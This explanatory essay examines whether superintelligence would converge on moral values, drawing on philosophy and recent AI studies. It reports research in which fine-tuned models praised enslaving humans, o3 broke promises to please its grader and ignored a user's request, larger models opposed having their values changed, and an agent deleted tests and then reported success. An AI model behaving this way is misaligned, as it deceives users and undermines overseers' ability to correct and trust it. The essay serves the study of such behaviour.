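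Philosophers have made their own versions of the inference. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody knowingly does wrong. In the twentieth century, Alan Gewirth argued that any agent needs freedom to pursue its goals, so it must claim a right to freedom. Its only basis for that claim is that it is an agent, so to be consistent it must grant every other agent the same right. The argument is weakest where it moves from needing freedom to claiming a right to it. A paperclip maximiser would need freedom to make paperclips, but it could try to stay free without thinking that anyone had a duty to leave it alone.

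### An argument for moral convergence

A more direct argument holds that every superintelligence would end up with moral goals:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks.
2. A good enough thinker can know them.
3. A superintelligence would be a good enough thinker, so it would know them.
4. Anyone who sincerely judges that an act is right is motivated to do it.
5. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what is right.

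The first premise is *moral realism*, and the fourth is a strong form of *moral internalism*. Häggström considered this line of thought in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) but thought the criticisms he examined were far from conclusive.

Both views are common among metaethicists, the philosophers who study what morality is. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers by the website PhilPapers, in which 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. In the same survey, 41% favoured internalism and 45% favoured externalism, the view that a person can sincerely judge an act to be right and feel no motivation to do it. But the argument needs both realism and internalism, and if the two views were unrelated, about 27% of metaethicists would hold both. Dung notes that realists are more likely than others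 to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower.

A forum post, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, argues more modestly that intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, including true moral beliefs, and that believing something is wrong is a good reason not to do it. It concludes that a superintelligence is likely to be moral, though other motives could outweigh the moral one.

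One reader objected that a series of tendencies doesn't make the final outcome likely. Suppose there are moral truths, and a superintelligence has a 70% chance of finding them, a 70% chance of being moved by them if it finds them, and a 70% chance that this motive, if it has it, outweighs its others. The chance that it ends up acting morally by this route is only about 34%. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why each step needs strong support.

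### Could it find the moral truth?

A superintelligence would know far more than people do about the facts that moral disputes often depend on. It might find out whether fish feel pain, for example, or which prison sentences prevent crime. It could also notice contradictions in people's moral views that nobody had spotted.

But removing errors and contradictions may not be enough to reach the truth. One person might think only the total amount of happiness matters, while another thinks some acts are wrong however much happiness they produce. Both could make their views consistent and still disagree. Realists can reply that people learn mathematics without experiments too, but mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, and moral philosophers have no similar agreed standard.

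Evolution makes the difficulty worse. Natural selection favoured moral feelings that helped our ancestors survive and have children, such as a special concern for relatives. People would probably have these feelings even if they matched no moral truth. This is the basis of what philosophers call evolutionary debunking arguments. A superintelligence that learned ethics from human writing would start with beliefs that evolution had shaped, and might not know which to keep.

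Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that evolutionary debunking arguments make it hard even to state the problem of giving AI the right values. They favour a "parliamentary approach", which usually means letting several moral outlooks share influence, as parties do in a parliament, so that no single one has to be right.

### Railton on moral learning

Peter Railton argues that moral ability and general intelligence may be hard to separate, and his view doesn't depend on internalism. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. People acquire much of this capacity through experience, starting in early childhood.

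A nurse who notices that a patient has gone quiet and is gripping the sheet has learned something medically useful, and also that the patient needs comfort. If the same learning serves both purposes, removing a machine's moral sensitivity might seriously damage the rest of its intelligence. Railton cites evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths, who tend to lack concern for others, as a sign that moral sensitivity and other kinds of intelligence are connected.

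Dung replied that a machine could understand morality without caring about it. Railton's definition includes responding appropriately as well as noticing, so his evidence has to support both. His case for noticing is strong, because a machine that couldn't tell when people were frightened would be bad at predicting what they would do. His case for responding appropriately is weaker. A skilled con artist may notice a widow's loneliness as quickly as a good nurse would, and then use it to get her savings. The evidence about psychopaths may also reflect how human brains develop, and a machine could develop differently.

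### The amoralist

A professor of moral philosophy could write excellent papers on cruelty, give her students wise advice, and convince everyone that people ought to help a neighbour in trouble, yet feel no motivation to help one herself. Philosophers call such a person an *amoralist*.

The amoralist is a standard objection to internalism, because she seems to judge that an act is right without being moved to do it. Strong internalists reply that she isn't really making a moral judgement. On one account, which goes back to R. M. Hare, she uses "ought" to mean "what other people call right". On another, she doesn't fully grasp what moral words mean.

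Dung points out that this reply doesn't rule out such a professor. Internalists can accept that someone could write all her papers and care about nobody. They disagree with externalists only about whether to call what she does "moral judgement".

The same is true of a machine. Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism allows this. It implies only that the machine was not making a sincere moral judgement, so the theory could be true without making anyone safer.

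The argument for moral convergence relies on an ambiguity in "knowing what is right". If the phrase means giving correct answers, a superintelligence could probably do it, but the amoralist suggests that one can give correct answers without being motivated by them. If it means making judgements that do motivate, the argument doesn't show that a superintelligence would make them. Müller and Cannon similarly argued that the case for AI risk changes the meaning of "intelligence" between premises.

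Many internalists hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or who are thinking rationally about what to do. Someone with severe depression may sincerely judge that she should visit a sick friend but feel no motivation to go. A machine might also fail to meet the condition, or it might feel some moral motivation but have stronger motives to do something else.

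A realist can give a better answer by comparing actions with beliefs. Someone who follows every step of a proof but doesn't accept its conclusion has made a mistake in reasoning, and doesn't merely lack a desire to believe it. The realist says that a person who sees that a child is drowning and that this is a reason to help makes the same kind of mistake if she isn't moved at all. On this view, a superintelligence that ignored moral reasons would be bad at reasoning, which we wouldn't expect of a mind that excels in virtually all fields.

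This answer explains what might be wrong with the amoralist, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would lack the same defect. A machine that often refused to believe good evidence would soon fail at its tasks, but one that ignored moral reasons could still build factories, win arguments and predict elections. Developers might therefore never notice the defect, or notice it only after the machine had become powerful. Even if the realist is right that such a machine is irrational, it could still be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition.

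### Would it protect its goals?

Perhaps a superintelligence could start out indifferent to morality and come to care later, as people sometimes do. The usual reason for doubting this is that it would judge any new goal by the goal it already has, as Häggström says of his paperclip maximiser. Bostrom calls keeping one's final goals unchanged *goal-content integrity*, and thinks that many kinds of agent would have an instrumental reason to want it. A common example is Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want anyone to die.

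Bostrom thinks this reason could be even more basic for software than the reason to survive. A program that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to last, as long as some copy keeps pursuing the same goal.

He also lists exceptions. An agent might already want to become more compassionate, or it might delete part of a complicated goal to save memory if that part would almost never affect its decisions. People change their goals more freely. For example, someone who doesn't especially like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake.

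In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. They distinguish *means-rationality* (taking suitable means to one's ends) from *ends-rationality* (choosing ends for good reasons). The usual argument for goal preservation relies only on means-rationality.

Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose interest overnight. She paints all day without pressing it, and on the second day she stops because she no longer wants a blue wall. According to Southan and colleagues, she never fails to take a means required by a goal she has at the time. She does abandon a goal, but that doesn't violate means-rationality.

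The obvious reply is that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button even though she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she presses. Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection, and answer that people normally must not throw away something they will need for a goal, but that the goal itself is an exception. Once Marian has abandoned the goal, she no longer fails to get anything she wants if the wall stays unpainted.

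A critic quoted in an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* responds that Marian can be irrational without ever failing to get what she wants at the time, because her mistake is to neglect a necessary step towards something she wants now. Another case supports the critic. A man who wants to live but plays Russian roulette for fun acts irrationally even if the gun doesn't fire. The timing argument also seems to lead to an implausible conclusion. If Marian drank a slow poison on the first day, she would have no goals on the second, so by the same reasoning her hopes for the wall would give her no reason not to drink it.

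Another participant traced the disagreement to how an agent scores the future. Suppose a machine wants paperclips and can choose to switch overnight to wanting cakes. Each day it makes ten of whatever it wants.

| Choice on day 1 | Day 1 | Day 2 | Score by the day 1 goal | Score by each day's own goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal | 10 paperclips | 10 paperclips | 20 | 20 |
| Switch to cakes | 10 paperclips | 10 cakes | 10 | 20 |

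A machine that judges both days by its present goal will refuse to switch goals, while one that judges each day by the goal it will have on that day has no preference between switching and keeping its goal. The weakness of the second kind is that it would do best by giving itself a goal that is very easy to achieve. If it could make the existence of stones its only goal, it could have a perfect score forever.

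Southan replied that the paper doesn't predict what machines will do or depend on any particular way of scoring. He agreed that keeping a goal is rational, since it usually helps an agent achieve that goal. He claims only that giving the goal up isn't irrational. He also found it plausible that real AI systems would protect their goals for other reasons, such as being built to care about them as people do.

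The critics have the better argument about agents that want things in the ordinary sense. Someone who wants a blue wall wants it to be blue tomorrow, however they feel about it then. But Southan and colleagues are right that an agent could have looser goals, and the definition of superintelligence allows this. So whether a particular machine protects its goals depends partly on how it works.

If a superintelligence does protect its goals from change, the order in which it learns things matters. A machine that wants paperclips before it learns any ethics would treat moral improvement as a threat to paperclip production. The same stability would help people if the machine's goals were good from the start. A machine whose final goal was to do whatever is right could still change its mind about honesty, punishment or animals without giving up that goal.

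### If the moral truth is unwelcome

In his 2014 book, Bostrom considers building a machine that would work out what is right and then act on it. People wouldn't have to solve ethics first, but the danger is that they might not like the machine's answer.

Suppose the moral truth is that everyone should produce as much pleasure as possible, no matter who or what feels it. Humans are probably not the most efficient way to do this, because they need food and sleep and spend much of their time bored or worried. A superintelligence that cared only about doing right might replace them with simpler minds that felt intense pleasure all the time, and if the theory is true, this would not be a moral mistake.

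Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the machine fills the rest of the reachable universe, about a hundred billion galaxies, with pleasure. But if morality requires as much pleasure as possible, the machine would have to use the Milky Way too. Bostrom also considers a machine that avoids doing wrong and otherwise does what people would want. This works only if morality leaves some choice. If anything less than the best is wrong, as it is on the pleasure-maximizing theory, people's wishes could only break ties.

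The unwelcome truth could be much milder. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. If that is a terrible wrong, a moral superintelligence might stop it, and many people would be furious. Their anger would not show that the superintelligence was mistaken, since slave owners were also furious about abolition, and they were wrong.

Dung briefly considers the extreme case, in which human extinction would be morally good, and says that people probably ought not to resist it. That doesn't clearly follow. Many people think someone may dodge a runaway tram even if it will then hit five others, because morality doesn't require people to give up their lives whenever doing so would make the overall outcome better. But Dung is right if morality requires everyone to bring about the best possible outcome.

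People would also have to know that the machine had found the truth. A reader of the forum post on moral realism remarked that if our moral beliefs are wrong, the correct ones could look nearly arbitrary to us. A machine that had discovered an unwelcome truth might look the same as one that had made an error, or one that was lying to get its way. People who wrongly refused the machine's plan could change their minds later, but if they wrongly agreed to their own extinction, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

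## What do the AI systems built so far show about intelligence and values?

Existing AI systems can't settle whether a superintelligence could have almost any final goal, because they are only some of the minds that are possible. They do provide evidence about which values current methods produce. A small amount of retraining can greatly change a model's behavior while adding little to its abilities. In one long training run, the model increasingly sided with whatever was grading it. Larger models also tend to state preferences that are more alike than those of smaller models, but this is probably because they learned from much the same text.

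### How a language model gets its abilities and habits

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. After each prediction, they adjust the model's internal numbers slightly to make the correct word more probable. The model learns grammar, facts, ways of reasoning, and how both kind and cruel people talk. At this stage, it can continue an honest letter or a fraudulent one about equally well.

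The next stages of training make the model useful. Lambert (2026) explains in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that developers show the model examples of good answers and then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. The grader may be a program that checks whether code works, or another model that imitates people's ratings. Lambert reports that the latest training uses about a million practice environments, and that reinforcement learning now generally takes more computing power than the first stage.

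The score used to train a model shapes both its skills and its dispositions. When a model's code passes a test, the model may have become better at writing sound code or better at passing tests, and the score is the same in either case.

### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues retrained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 coding examples. In each one, a user asked for help and received code with a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. When asked about subjects other than coding, the retrained model sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

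They also retrained a copy on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as teaching a computer security class. The code had the same flaws, but this copy did not give malicious answers on other subjects. The broad change therefore seems to depend on the intentions that the answers imply.

A few thousand coding examples can hardly have taught the model much about the world, so its conduct changed far more than its knowledge did. In that sense, its values changed separately from its intelligence. The experiment also suggests that a model's dispositions are connected, since otherwise the retraining would have made the model careless about code without changing the rest of its conduct.

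Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage is broad but uneven, with some questions drawing much worse answers than others. They could partly predict which questions would do so from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes a prompt, even when they recorded these before the narrow retraining. They also tried different training schedules, but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task just as well and behaved better elsewhere.

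Good conduct can spread in the same way. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, describe an OpenAI study in which rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved its results on several tests of alignment, meaning how well its conduct fits what people want. Samyani and Jozdien repeated the study with a smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20B, which improved on subjects outside its training and became harder to corrupt with instructions to play a bad character. The effect was much weaker in other models, perhaps because the training examples were not good enough to improve them or because they had less room to improve.

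### Siding with the grader

A model that tries to do what its developers intend and a model that tries to please its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run meant to improve the model's abilities, which included no safety training.

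They generated thousands of fake news articles, memos and papers about a world in which the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They retrained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

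| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version usually did what it had learned the grader wanted, whether that meant lying or telling the truth, so it usually went against the leadership.

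The documents clearly affected the early version too, since both sets made it break far fewer promises than before, but the late version may simply have absorbed them better. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during training. When they set other authorities against each other, such as users against leadership, the results changed comparatively little. This is only partial evidence against the idea that the late version absorbed the documents better, because a model with no preference between users and leadership would show no difference however well it had absorbed them.

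*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this *reward-seeking* from *reward-hacking*, which is getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. A program for a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles collecting points. It was hacking its reward, though it had no concept of reward. A model is seeking reward without hacking it if it considers faking a test result but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. That model behaves well, but it might not if nobody were checking.

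Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and reported no such change. The two models differ in many ways, so it isn't clear why only one showed the change.

The o3 result counts against the idea that greater ability brings better values. The run was meant to make the model more capable, but it also made the model more likely to act against its developers' wishes. In this case, greater ability may well have been connected to worse values.

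### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. One outcome was receiving a pet parrot, and another was AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers then looked for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would explain each model's choices. In their formula, the chance that a model chooses outcome x over outcome y is

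P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² measures how much that utility varies from one question to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A model's preferences are coherent when utilities fitted to some of its choices also predict the others.

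Larger models had more coherent preferences. A sign of incoherence is a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%.

Larger models had more similar preferences to one another than smaller models did. Some trends looked good, such as a stronger dislike of gaining power by force, but larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed, which fits Bostrom's argument that agents tend to protect their goals. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

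Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this growing agreement comes from overlapping training text, in which case it may not support the idea that intelligent minds converge on the same values. Students who learn from the same textbook will also agree with one another, including about its mistakes. A better test would compare highly capable models trained on very different texts.

Later studies cast doubt on the coherence too. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that fitting utilities to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test of coherence. If a model would rather have a new medicine than a new museum, it should still prefer the medicine when the medicine works better. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison if it never chose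 a better version less often than a worse one. The table shows how often three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed.

| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle-sized model did best, so coherence did not simply rise with size. Time to reason helped all three models, and the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. The test is strict in that one small dip counts as a failure, but it is also lenient, because a model that rejected all seven versions every time would pass.

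Other findings also depend on the method. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that leading models' cultural preferences were "surprisingly erratic". *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), which used an international survey of human values and about 150,000 queries to models, reports a "crystallized value core" in advanced models but holds that no single fixed set of scores describes a model's values accurately. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) rejects the assumption behind Mazeika and colleagues' method and argues that human values don't come from a single utility function either.

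### Do models act on the preferences they state?

A person who prefers one charity to another will usually work harder to raise money for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for something similar in seven AI models. They first worked out how each model ranked outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from particular countries. The rankings were coherent and predicted about 94% of the choices that the researchers had held back for checking.

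They then gave the models four kinds of writing task and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition. The models had ranked some of these outcomes highly and others low. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome each entry was written for.

| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
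| Strong encouragement against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit from the preferred outcome. Plain encouragement improved the models' work, so they had room to do better. They also responded to the outcomes, writing worse entries when winning would fund something harmful. But Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the worse entries may reflect direct training more than the models' own rankings.

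A model's answers about what it prefers are weak evidence of what it will work for. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty predicted their later actions substantially better than the preferences they stated. This gap resembles the one between knowing what is right and being motivated to do it, though it may also mean that the models never had the preferences they stated.

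### What training selects for

Training works a little like natural selection because it strengthens some tendencies and weakens others. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes a definition of a "cognitive pattern" as a computation inside an AI that influences its actions. For example, a cleaning robot might have a pattern that makes it grab whatever looks like rubbish. If grabbing leads to high scores, training gives that pattern more influence.

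In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues set out a mathematical framework for this process in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. They want to measure which pressures make a trait more common during training, so that developers can remove the causes of bad traits. They tested the framework in reinforcement learning experiments.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at tasks. If they all come from ten environments, a trick that works in only one environment could help on about 100 attempts. If every attempt comes from a different environment, the trick could help on only one. Reasoning about what the grader will reward could help on all 1,000 attempts in either case. In the toy model, enough variety in training can make this reasoning dominant even if it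 is very rare at the start.

Selection also continues after training, since companies keep the models that people like and drop the others. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models this with a population of copies that all follow the same policy and face the same situation at the same time. Suppose the copies must either send a document or withhold it, and people reward sending 80% of the time and withholding the rest of the time. Each rewarded copy leaves two copies, and the others leave none. If every copy always sends, the population disappears the first time people reward withholding. If 80% of the copies send and 20% withhold, the population grows by about 21% per round in the long run. With an even split, it doesn't grow. A mixture is therefore best for survival, even though sending is the better choice for any single copy.

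### Would competition favour some goals?

Some critics of the orthogonality thesis extend this reasoning to superintelligence. They argue that when minds compete in a complicated world, those that value learning, keeping their options open and becoming more intelligent will tend to survive. They expect such minds to outcompete one that cares only about paperclips.

A patient paperclip maximiser might compete just as well, however, because it could put off making paperclips until it had beaten its rivals. The critics' argument is stronger for minds that can't plan so far ahead. A program learning to play *Minecraft*, for instance, is more likely to win if its designers reward it for exploring and gathering resources than if they reward it only for winning. People likewise evolved hunger and curiosity instead of a simple desire to spread their genes. As a result, they can use contraception,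 even though their desires evolved by helping to spread those genes.

Heylighen also thinks that natural selection explains why living things have values, but draws a more comforting conclusion about language models. An animal dies unless it keeps finding food and avoiding danger, so evolution gave it a drive to preserve itself. A language model has no body to maintain, and Heylighen argues that its goals come from its users' requests. He concludes that it has no goals of its own and no motive to dominate anyone.

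The experiments on o3 are evidence against part of Heylighen's argument. In one example selected by Højmark and colleagues, a user asked for an odd number, but the model was also shown information about a grader that rewarded even numbers. It deliberately ignored the user's request in order to satisfy the grader. The model had no body to protect, but training had still given it a tendency that didn't come from the user. Heylighen could still be right that language models lack a basic drive to survive.

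Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can accept that selection favours some goals. They claim that a mind with almost any goal could exist, and that selection affects only which minds are common. Just as a watchmaker can make a wristwatch that natural selection would never produce, someone who understood intelligence well enough might deliberately build a mind whose goal would never have survived competition or emerged from ordinary training.

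The selection arguments are more useful for predicting which goals real machines will have, but they give little reason to expect goals that are good for people. A mind that valued knowledge and growth for their own sake might do very well in competition and still take the land and energy that people need.

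## Would a superintelligence have to be conscious or wise?

Bostrom's definition does not require a superintelligence to be conscious, because it concerns only what a mind can do. Some philosophers think a machine with the right organisation would be conscious anyway. Others think a superintelligence would have no use for consciousness, while still others think it could not master every field without being conscious. A superintelligence would have to be very good at wise judgement, but it might not follow its own advice.

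### What a mind does and what it is like

A smoke alarm and a person can both detect smoke, but only the person smells it. Philosophers call a being conscious if there is *something it is like* to be it, and they call the felt qualities of experience, such as the smell of smoke, *qualia*. Knowing everything a machine can do would not tell us whether it has qualia.

Bostrom deliberately left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, quotes his 2014 book as "noncommittal regarding qualia". He was concerned with what such a machine would do to the world, which need not depend on whether it is conscious. MIRI gives the example of a person trapped on a giant chessboard while the chess computer Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that could crush them. The person would care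 how well Deep Blue chooses moves but hardly care whether it knows it is playing chess.

### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program cannot by itself give a machine understanding. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains, he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man follows the rules, matching symbols by their shapes, and passes out good answers. The people outside think someone in the room understands Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word. A computer also just handles symbols by rule, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand them either.

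A common reply is that the man is one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. The philosopher David Cole countered by imagining that each of his own neurons was conscious. The neurons might know no English, and might find it incredible that together they produced someone who did. But Cole does understand English, so a system may understand a language even if none of its parts do.

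Searle also compared thinking with digestion in a review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books. He argued that nobody expects a perfect computer simulation of a stomach to digest a pizza, so nobody should expect a simulated brain to be conscious. But a computer that simulates an adding machine does add. The two sides disagree about whether consciousness is more like digestion or addition, and Searle's analogy doesn't settle that question.

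In a 2014 review of Bostrom's book, Searle argued that superintelligent computers could not set out to destroy humanity, because without consciousness they would have no real desires and so no real malice. Häggström replies in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* that Searle himself admits a computer might duplicate all the outward behaviour of a brain. Something in that computer would have to function as a desire. Häggström calls it a "z-desire", after the philosophers' *zombie*, which behaves like a person but has no experience. Chess programs already have z-desires. For example, a program that adjusts its play through practice games may come to favour putting both rooks on the c-file, although no programmer told it to. The effect on its opponent is the same whether or not the program really wants the rooks there.

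If Searle is right, no computer is a mind merely because it runs the right program, however well it performs. But he sees no objection in principle to an artificial mind whose hardware duplicates the brain's power to cause consciousness.

### Replacing a brain piece by piece

David Chalmers thinks that any system with the same organisation as a conscious brain would also be conscious, whatever it is made of. Organisation here means the pattern of causes and effects among the parts, described in enough detail to determine how the whole system behaves. He defended this view in a 1995 paper, "Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia".

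Suppose surgeons replace a man's neurons one at a time with silicon chips. Each chip responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did, so his behaviour never changes. If the finished silicon brain has no experience, the man's experience must have stopped somewhere along the way. It could have vanished all at once, but then replacing a single neuron out of about 86 billion would have ended it. Or it could have faded, so that halfway through the operation the man would look at a bright red shirt, experience a faint pink, and sincerely insist that he was seeing bright red. He would be reasoning normally, yet he would be wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing. Chalmers finds both outcomes so implausible that he concludes the man stays conscious throughout.

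Searle had imagined a similar operation in his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. In one version the patient goes blind and tries to shout that he can't see, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. But "I'm going blind" would be a new thought, and nothing in the brain's workings has changed that could produce it, since every chip is doing what its neuron did.

Chalmers's argument is persuasive about copies of brains, but a superintelligence might be organised very differently. On his view, a faithful electronic copy of a human brain would be conscious even if it ran a million times faster. A superintelligence of some other design might give better answers than the copy and still lack whatever feature of the brain's organisation matters for consciousness.

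### No use for consciousness?

The philosopher Susan Schneider suspects that the most intelligent systems will not be conscious. In *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien*, a 2016 Nautilus essay, she notes that people are conscious of only a small part of their mental processing, mainly the part that deals with new tasks. A learner driver thinks about every gear change, while an experienced driver can cover a familiar road with hardly a thought. A superintelligence would be an expert at everything, so it might do everything the way the experienced driver does. If it could redesign itself, it might remove consciousness to save effort. Companies might also choose not to build conscious machines, to avoid accusations of robot slavery.

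Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is Most of the Intelligence in the Universe Non-Conscious AI?*, replies that a superintelligence would never run out of new problems. Mathematical problems can be arbitrarily hard, and a machine with rivals as clever as itself would always gain by outthinking them. He adds that a large system must share information widely among its parts to act coherently, and several leading theories closely tie such sharing to consciousness. On these theories, if an AI detects bright light from one direction, reports it to other AIs, and adjusts its hearing and long-term plans accordingly, it consciously sees the light.

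A reader who designs AI systems objected that the code for sharing information resembles the code for recognising objects, and that nothing in it seems likely to produce experience. Schwitzgebel answered that he meant information sharing only as a sign of consciousness, in a system that is already a plausible candidate for being conscious.

He is right about new problems, since even chess has too many possible games for any machine to work through. But he and Schneider both generalize from humans, in whom consciousness accompanies attention and learning. A machine might learn without consciousness, or it might be conscious and gain nothing from having that consciousness removed.

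Schneider suggests that brain implants could provide evidence about whether silicon can support consciousness. If doctors someday replace parts of the brain responsible for attention or working memory with silicon chips, and patients lose some of their experience, that kind of chip may be unable to support consciousness. Chalmers's thought experiment shows a problem with this test. A patient whose chip did exactly what the neurons had done would report no loss of experience, even if there was one. If the patient did report a loss, the chip must have failed to do everything the neurons did, and the fault might lie in its design rather than in silicon.

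If Schneider is right, a superintelligence could reason, plan and remember without being conscious. Whether to call it a mind would then be largely a choice of words, but whether switching it off could wrong it would still be a substantive question, much like the one at the android Data's trial in *Star Trek*. Schneider also worries that a machine with no experience might see no reason to value creatures that have it. Consciousness would be a weak safeguard, though, since people are conscious and know that pigs can suffer, but still eat them.

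### Pearce's full-spectrum superintelligence

The philosopher David Pearce thinks an unconscious machine could be at most one part of a complete superintelligence. Pearce (2020), in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, describes *full-spectrum superintelligence* as mastery of both the formal and the subjective properties of mind, or "Turing plus Shulgin". Alexander Shulgin was a chemist who made new psychedelic drugs and tried them on himself. Pearce holds that a digital computer could do formal work like Turing's but could never explore experience as Shulgin did, because it would have none.

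His reason is the *binding problem*. When someone watches a red ball roll past, different groups of brain cells register its colour, shape and motion, yet the person sees one ball. Pearce argues in his slides, *Full-Spectrum Superintelligence*, that the separate parts of an ordinary computer can never combine into one experience, whatever program they run. He conjectures that brains manage it through quantum superposition, in which several states of a physical system combine into a single state.

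The usual objection is that brains are too warm for this. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that superpositions in neurons would break down within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. Pearce replies that if standard quantum mechanics is correct, the superpositions must exist, and that experiments could test his conjecture. But superpositions that brief are a poor candidate for explaining a steady view of a rolling ball.

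Pearce's claim that experience is a subject to master doesn't depend on quantum physics. A machine that had never tasted anything might still predict which wines people would enjoy, or design a drug that gave them new sensations. It would lack only first-hand experience of the results. Such a machine could still meet Bostrom's definition, but Pearce thinks the gap is enormous, since he expects there to be billions of kinds of experience, as different from one another as waking is from dreaming. He therefore expects full-spectrum superintelligence to combine unconscious software, brain implants and genetically altered people. On his account, the software alone would not be a mind, and our descendants would be part of the superintelligence.

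### Pursuing a goal and judging it

A woman who wins every lawsuit against her brothers may be a brilliant litigant but still unwise. In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) distinguishes intelligence, the ability to pursue a given goal well, from wisdom, the ability to judge whether the goal is worth pursuing. One of Chang's examples is an AI agent told to clean up a codebase. It deletes the tests, removes inconvenient files and reports success. The code looks tidier, but its owners have lost the tests that would show them when it breaks.

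Chang proposes adding a separate layer to AI systems that examines each goal before the system acts on it. The layer would assess how far ahead the goal takes consequences into account, whose interests it includes, and which losses would be irreversible. It could then revise the goal, take a reversible step while gathering more evidence, refuse, or refer the decision to people. People would set and update its standards. The paper gives no formulas for measuring wisdom and reports no experiments, so it does not yet show that such a layer would work.

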